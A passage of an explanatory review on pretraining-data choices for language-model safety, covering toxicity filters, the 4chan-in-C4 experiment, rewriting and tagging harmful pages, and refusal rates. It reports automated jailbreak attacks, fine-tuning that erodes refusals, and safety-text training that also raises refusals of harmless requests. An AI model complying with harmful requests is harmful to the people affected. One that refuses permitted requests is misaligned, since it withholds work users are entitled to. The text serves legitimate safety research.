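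This would also explain why filtering can make a model worse at detecting toxic text. A model trained without toxic pages has still seen nearly all the same words in harmless ones, so it can't identify toxic text by its unfamiliar words. Phishing letters are even harder to detect, because their writers deliberately use the vocabulary of ordinary business. The success with medical refusals is therefore little reason to expect a model trained without manipulative text to learn to recognise manipulation.

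### Whose writing filters remove

Besides the disproportionate losses of African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities, Dodge and colleagues found little English from countries such as India and Nigeria in the filtered C4, according to Longpre and colleagues' review. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommended against such filtering. Luccioni and Viviano recommended stronger filtering because they were more concerned about the hateful and pornographic pages that filters miss. With a given classifier, a developer can remove less harmless text only by missing more harmful text, and vice versa.

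The losses carry over to the finished model. Longpre et al. cite two 2021 studies, by Xu et al. and Welbl et al., in which attempts to make models less toxic also made them worse at predicting text from under-represented groups. Steering a model's output with a toxicity classifier reduced toxicity more than filtering its training text did, but it also worsened these predictions the most.

Quality filters have social biases. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues examined the kind of quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. Longpre and colleagues report that the filter favoured language more common in wealthier American postcodes, and that its scores didn't track factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

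O'Brien and colleagues still list cultural bias among the main difficulties in curating training data, citing the older studies and *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a 2025 survey by Stranisci and Hardmeier. The problem depends on what a filter targets. Their own filter targets biology, and few dialects or communities have a distinctive way of writing about reverse genetics, so the text it wrongly removes is probably mostly scientific. A toxicity filter, by contrast, wrongly removes text by people who use reclaimed slurs, describe abuse or argue with bigots.

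Replies that explain what is wrong with hatred matter to the argument that human text teaches good values. A filter that made as many mistakes as Perspective did in Gligorić and colleagues' test would discard a fifth of them. A token-level filter could keep most of each reply, but if it removed a quoted slur, the remaining text might no longer show what the writer was objecting to.

### What developers disclose

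Developers used to describe their filters, at least in general terms. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's T5 used a word list, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used Google's SafeSearch, and Google's LaMDA used classifiers called "safety discriminators".

Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies now include basic data filtering in their safety work, citing reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues cite similar statements from 2025, including one in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but found that none of these developers said precisely what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they checked the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company's filter resembles the mildest in Longpre and colleagues' study, which removed 2% of C4 and barely changed toxic output, or the strictest, which removed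 39%.

A finished model's behaviour doesn't show this either. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The model refuses harmful requests or steers the conversation elsewhere 88.9% of the time, and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. But Reflection AI also gave it safety training after pretraining, so these rates don't isolate the effect of the choice of web text. To measure that effect, a developer would have to put base models trained on filtered and unfiltered text through the same post-training and publish both results.

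Developers have some reason not to publish everything. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but not the documents they had filtered out, because a collection of documents about dangerous biology would help the people they wanted to stop. That reason doesn't apply to the filter's threshold, its error rates or the share of text removed.

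## Keeping harmful text and teaching the model what it is

Some researchers would leave harmful text in the corpus instead of filtering it out, or even add more, because they think a model must represent harm clearly before later training can steer it away from harm. Others would keep the subject matter but rewrite or label it, so that the model also learns what is wrong with it. Both groups expect a model trained only on safe text to be harder to make safe, but they disagree about whether exposure to harmful text is enough.

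### Why suppressing a rare concept can damage others

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from earlier evidence that post-training bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. They argue that if the ability will survive anyway, developers may as well make it easy to locate in later training. Removing toxic text from the training data could make the ability harder to locate because of the way models store concepts.

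A model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. It has far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length one. An entanglement of 0 means that a concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares its whole line with another concept.

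Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for blunt instructions. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from blunt instructions, so a developer who suppresses insults may make the model worse at writing recipes. If the overlap were 0.2, the shift away from blunt instructions would be a quarter of the size.

Some entanglement is unavoidable. When a model stores N concepts in M dimensions, the most entangled one has an entanglement of at least

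√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

Li and colleagues trained tiny models with four dimensions on 12 patterns, which makes this minimum 0.43. The patterns came from three artificial sources. The researchers varied how much data one source supplied and trained each version ten times. When that source supplied little data, its patterns were more entangled than the others. As it supplied more, the entanglement of its patterns fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

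This supports the idea that rare concepts get tangled up with others, though patterns from a random process are much simpler than toxicity. Extra toxic text might also make some other concept harder to control, because giving one concept more room in a crowded space can push others closer together. Li and colleagues checked their larger models for lost abilities but not for this effect.

### Adding 4chan to C4

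To test the idea on a language model, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of C4 for every version and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained each version twice.

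Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic statements in ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups. They also generated more toxic text, at least until 4chan made up 20% of the training data.

Li and colleagues then tried to reduce the toxicity by asking the models to be respectful, fine-tuning them on example conversations, and using the preference-training method DPO. They also tried steering the models by shifting the activations of some attention heads (small components of the model) away from toxicity during text generation. They chose the 30 heads that best distinguished toxic from harmless text.

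The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on data that is 10% 4chan. Toxicity is the Perspective API score, from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from ToxiGen and from Gehman and colleagues' collection. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, where lower means better predictions.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Gehman prompts, C4 only | Gehman prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
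|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Request to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

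The DPO result is the best evidence for the theory. DPO barely changed the C4 model but made the 4chan model much less toxic on both sets of prompts, with almost no difference in loss. Example conversations gave the 4chan model an advantage of only about two points.

Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering damaged that model more. Strong steering raised its perplexity from about 14 to 25, compared with a rise from about 13 to 18 for the C4 model. A fairer comparison holds the loss constant. At a loss of 2.65, interpolating between the C4 model's results gives toxicity of about 35 on ToxiGen and 24 on Gehman and colleagues' prompts, while the 4chan model scored 16 and 20. At a loss of 2.85, the interpolated C4 figures are about 21 and 15, compared with 8 and 14 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model kept a large advantage on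 ToxiGen but had almost none on the other prompts once the steering was stronger.

ToxiGen may also favour the 4chan model. Li and colleagues used ToxiGen statements to measure how well each attention head recognised toxicity. If they took the steering directions from the same data, the steering would work best on similar prompts.

With steering, the best share of 4chan text was 10%, and the benefit shrank at higher shares. Ten percent is well above the share of toxic text in ordinary web data. Li and colleagues advise developers to experiment to find the right share for their own models.

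### Other explanations for the 4chan result

Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny models. In Olmo-1B, they tested how accurately a simple classifier could detect toxicity from each attention head. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, and it rose noticeably for a few heads. This shows that the model represented toxicity more clearly, but a clear representation can still overlap with other concepts.

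The comparison model's training data, C4, also contained toxic text. Mendu and colleagues classified 2.1% of its pages as toxic, although Li and colleagues describe it as almost completely clean. If those pages are of average length, the comparison model was trained on about 420 million toxic tokens. The experiment therefore compares the effects of a little scattered toxic text with those of a large, concentrated amount.

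That concentration could itself explain the result. 4chan posts have their own slang, topics and layout, so a language model can easily learn them as a separate kind of writing. In the mixture model, this makes the harmful component easier to distinguish. If the language model associates most insults with that kind of writing, DPO can suppress them together. Training on insults scattered through novels and news reports might not have the same benefit.

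A model trained on C4 plus harmless posts from another forum would help to test this. It would also control for the amount of text, since the 4chan models were trained on more tokens than the C4 model. Li and colleagues compared models at equal numbers of tokens, but only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores ranged from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, so the 4chan posts did no obvious damage on that test.

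A lower Perspective score may mean only that the model expresses the same prejudice more politely. A politer model also doesn't necessarily refuse harmful requests. The DPO training used UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferred answers, and when other researchers later trained models on the same collection, the models became much less likely to refuse.

Li and colleagues did test harmful requests, using an automated attack that searches for strings of text that make a model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests to the C4 model and 82% of those to the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5%. The standard error of that 7.5-point difference is about 4.9 points if the two sets of results are independent, so chance could easily explain it. Strong steering had also damaged the 4chan model more, and a less coherent model is less likely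 to give a usable harmful answer.

Li and colleagues tested one small model size and one unusually abusive forum, which is too little to support their claim to have definitively answered whether to filter toxic data. But the DPO result is large enough to be worth repeating at a larger scale.

### Rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them

Maini and colleagues agree that deleting harmful text is a mistake, but they don't recommend leaving it unchanged. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, and changed the training text about harmful subjects.

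They started from the pages with a safety score of 0, the safest on their scale, and added rewritten versions of pages that scored 1 to 3. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote those pages in 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, with instructions to keep the facts and explain the risks. Together with related material, the rewritten text came to over 100 billion tokens.

For pages that scored 4 or 5, the researchers generated conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations, so that the model would be trained on refusals in many settings. They then turned these conversations into "moral education" articles about the ethics involved.

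All the models then received the same instruction training, including examples of refusals. At this stage they rarely complied with harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data. Differences appeared after Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which contain nothing harmful. The attack success rate of the model trained on raw web text nearly quadrupled. The table gives the rates after the maths training, and each row from the third onwards builds on the one above.

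| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average on standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten harmful pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | – |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |

In Maini and colleagues' figures, rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points, refusals by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1, although they write that moral education brought the largest gain. The moral education articles retell the refusal conversations, so they might have helped more if they had come first.

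The refusals are also close to what the test measures, so a model trained on many refusals of harmful requests has practised the right answer, whether or not it has learned the reasons. Of the three additions, the rewritten pages best test whether explanation helps, because they teach the model about harm rather than simply showing it how to refuse.

The safety gains seem to have come with little loss of usefulness. Benchmark scores hardly changed, and Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. However, their introduction mentions a modest effect on helpfulness from unnecessary refusals, which doesn't quite fit that result.

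### What the safest-text model was missing

The model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on raw text. Maini and colleagues conclude that it never learned how to respond to unsafe material because its training data contained none, but at least three other explanations are possible.

The filter removed much more than harmful text. It discarded every page with a score above 0, and the scoring erred towards false alarms. Many of the discarded pages probably discussed crime, war or abuse without promoting them, so the training data lost criticism of harm as well as harmful text. The result therefore can't show which loss made the model easier to manipulate.

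Its text may also have been less varied, with fewer arguments, confessions and unpleasant characters. Missing facts are a less likely cause. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe pages risks losing knowledge, but the model's benchmark average was within 0.1 points of the raw-text model's. However, those benchmarks mostly test school subjects and common sense, so a model could do well on them while knowing little about how people threaten or deceive one another.

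Chance may also have contributed. The gap between the two models is only five points, and even models trained on the same data can differ in how much a round of maths training changes them.

Llama 3.1 8B, which rewrote the pages, is an assistant that its developer had already trained to be safe, so its rewrites carry over its cautious, explanatory manner. The new model may have improved because it learned that manner rather than the reasons against any particular harm. Maini and colleagues could have checked this by having Llama rewrite harmless pages in the same 12 formats.

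### Labelling harmful text

A label can tell a model that a text is harmful without explaining why. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues studied pretraining on text with scores for how well it matched human preferences. In conditional training, one form of this, the model learns to predict each token given both the preceding text and a label c for the whole passage:

−Σ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

After training, a developer gives the model the label for good text, and the model continues from there. The model still learns from the bad passages but associates them with a different label. According to Maini and colleagues, models of around 100 million parameters produced less toxic text after this training than models that were fine-tuned instead.

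Prabhumoye and colleagues, also in 2023, put toxicity labels into the text itself. One version gave each passage's Perspective score, and the other added a sentence stating whether the passage was toxic. Li and colleagues compared both methods with extra exposure to toxic text. On ToxiGen prompts, toxicity was 22.0 with scores and 19.0 with sentences, lower than the 27.5 for the 4chan model after DPO. On Gehman and colleagues' prompts, the labels barely helped. Toxicity was 28.3 with scores and 30.1 with sentences, compared with 13.0 for the 4chan model.

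Maini and colleagues' harmfulness tags work differently. The researchers inserted a special warning token at random points in harmful text, equal to about 5% of its length, and never in safe text. To predict these tokens well, the model has to estimate whether the text so far is harmful. The best probability for a tag at the next position is roughly

0.05 × P(harmful | text so far).

If the model estimates a 90% chance that a passage is harmful, it should give the tag a probability of 4.5%. If it estimates a 10% chance, it should give the tag a probability of 0.5%. The tag's probability therefore works as a built-in harm detector.

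SafeBeam, a search procedure, uses this detector while the model generates text. It keeps several possible continuations, discards the half with the highest tag probability at each step, and chooses the most likely of the rest. It ranks the candidates only against one another, so if all of them are harmful, it still keeps those that seem least harmful.

The attack success rate after the maths training was about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in later fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that tags work better when introduced early. But the model with late tags had received standard pretraining, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. The 8% figure probably also depends on SafeBeam, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 20% to 8% came from what the model learned and how much from SafeBeam's effect on word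 choice.

### Tests from 2026

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by Maini's group, so it is not an independent replication. The researchers trained the same kind of model on 600 billion tokens of text. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. They trained a fourth model only on safe text. They ran the experiment both with and without tags.

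Among the base models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe with ordinary text generation. This fits the earlier result, but the comparison had the same confounds. The experiment didn't include a model trained on raw web text, so it can't show whether exposure to harmful text without any explanation would have helped.

The timing results are mixed evidence for the theory that a clearer representation of harm makes a model safer. Models given the tagged and rewritten material from the start had the clearest internal distinction between safe and harmful text. With ordinary generation, though, the safest base models were those given it after 20% or 60% of training. Starting early was better when SafeBeam directly used the tags. A clear representation may therefore help most when a developer has a tool that acts on it, such as SafeBeam or Li and colleagues' steering.

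An independent study, *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), came closer to comparing exposure to harmful text with explanation of it. The researchers took a one-billion-parameter model trained on 49 billion tokens and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens of different kinds of text. For one copy, they used "safety text", which consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or corrections of those drafts. For another, they used "normative text" on how AI systems should behave, from sources such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. For a third, they used ordinary educational web pages.

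All the copies then received the same instruction training, after which they refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on UltraFeedback made them less likely to refuse. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the copy trained on web pages, but by only 24.0 for the copy trained on safety text. The normative text gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so general principles apparently helped little without examples of harm.

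Lu and colleagues did not train a copy on the unsafe drafts alone, so the protection could have come from the drafts, the critiques or the combination. *Alignment Pretraining* has the same limitation, because its documents about well-behaved AI systems often describe the AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it.

The protection also depended on when the model was trained on the safety text. Refusals fell by an average of 20.9 points when 500 million tokens of ordinary web text came before the safety text, and by 35.9 points in the reverse order. This is some evidence against the view that safety lessons must come early to last, although Lu and colleagues gave their model much less safety text than Maini and colleagues did.

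The benefit shrank as the amount of earlier training grew. Adding 500 million tokens of safety text saved 9.1 points of refusals after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after four trillion. If the effect depends on the safety text's share of the total, a model trained on four trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to get the 9.1-point benefit.

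The copy trained on safety text refused more requests, including harmless ones, but a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the outputs were. Lu and colleagues describe the effect as a broad tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to identify harmful requests.

Two other results limit the claim that exposure helps. In *Alignment Pretraining*, bad examples added late in training left models more misaligned even after post-training. Rathi and Radford taught their token-filtered model to refuse medical questions, so a model doesn't always need to know a subject to learn to refuse questions about it.

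### How to separate exposure from explanation

A better experiment would start with one set of harmful pages and train models that differ only in how they treat it:

| Treatment of the harmful pages | Harmful wording | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with harmless pages of a similar style | No | No |
| Keep unchanged | Yes | No |
| Rewrite to explain the harm | No | Yes |
| Keep, followed by a critique | Yes | Yes |

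If exposure helps on its own, the model trained on the unchanged pages should be safer after post-training than the one trained on the replacements. If the benefit comes from explanation, the rewritten pages should work better than the unchanged ones, and adding a critique should help more than adding the same amount of neutral commentary. Training another model on the unchanged pages with only a warning label would test whether marking pages as harmful is enough or whether the text must also explain why they are harmful.

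All the models should train on the same number of tokens, and the same language model should generate the replacements, rewrites and critiques. Otherwise a benefit could come from extra text or from an assistant's cautious prose. The pages about harm in the rest of the corpus should also stay the same, because ordinary web text already explains much of it.

The test would need about 1,500 harmful requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 38.8% and 43.8%, at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also need to repeat the pretraining several times, because adding requests doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

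The harmful pages should include manipulation as well as abuse. Explanation probably matters more for phishing letters than for insults, because an insult's wording and the angry replies around it show that it is hostile, but someone has to tell the model that a phishing letter didn't come from the bank.
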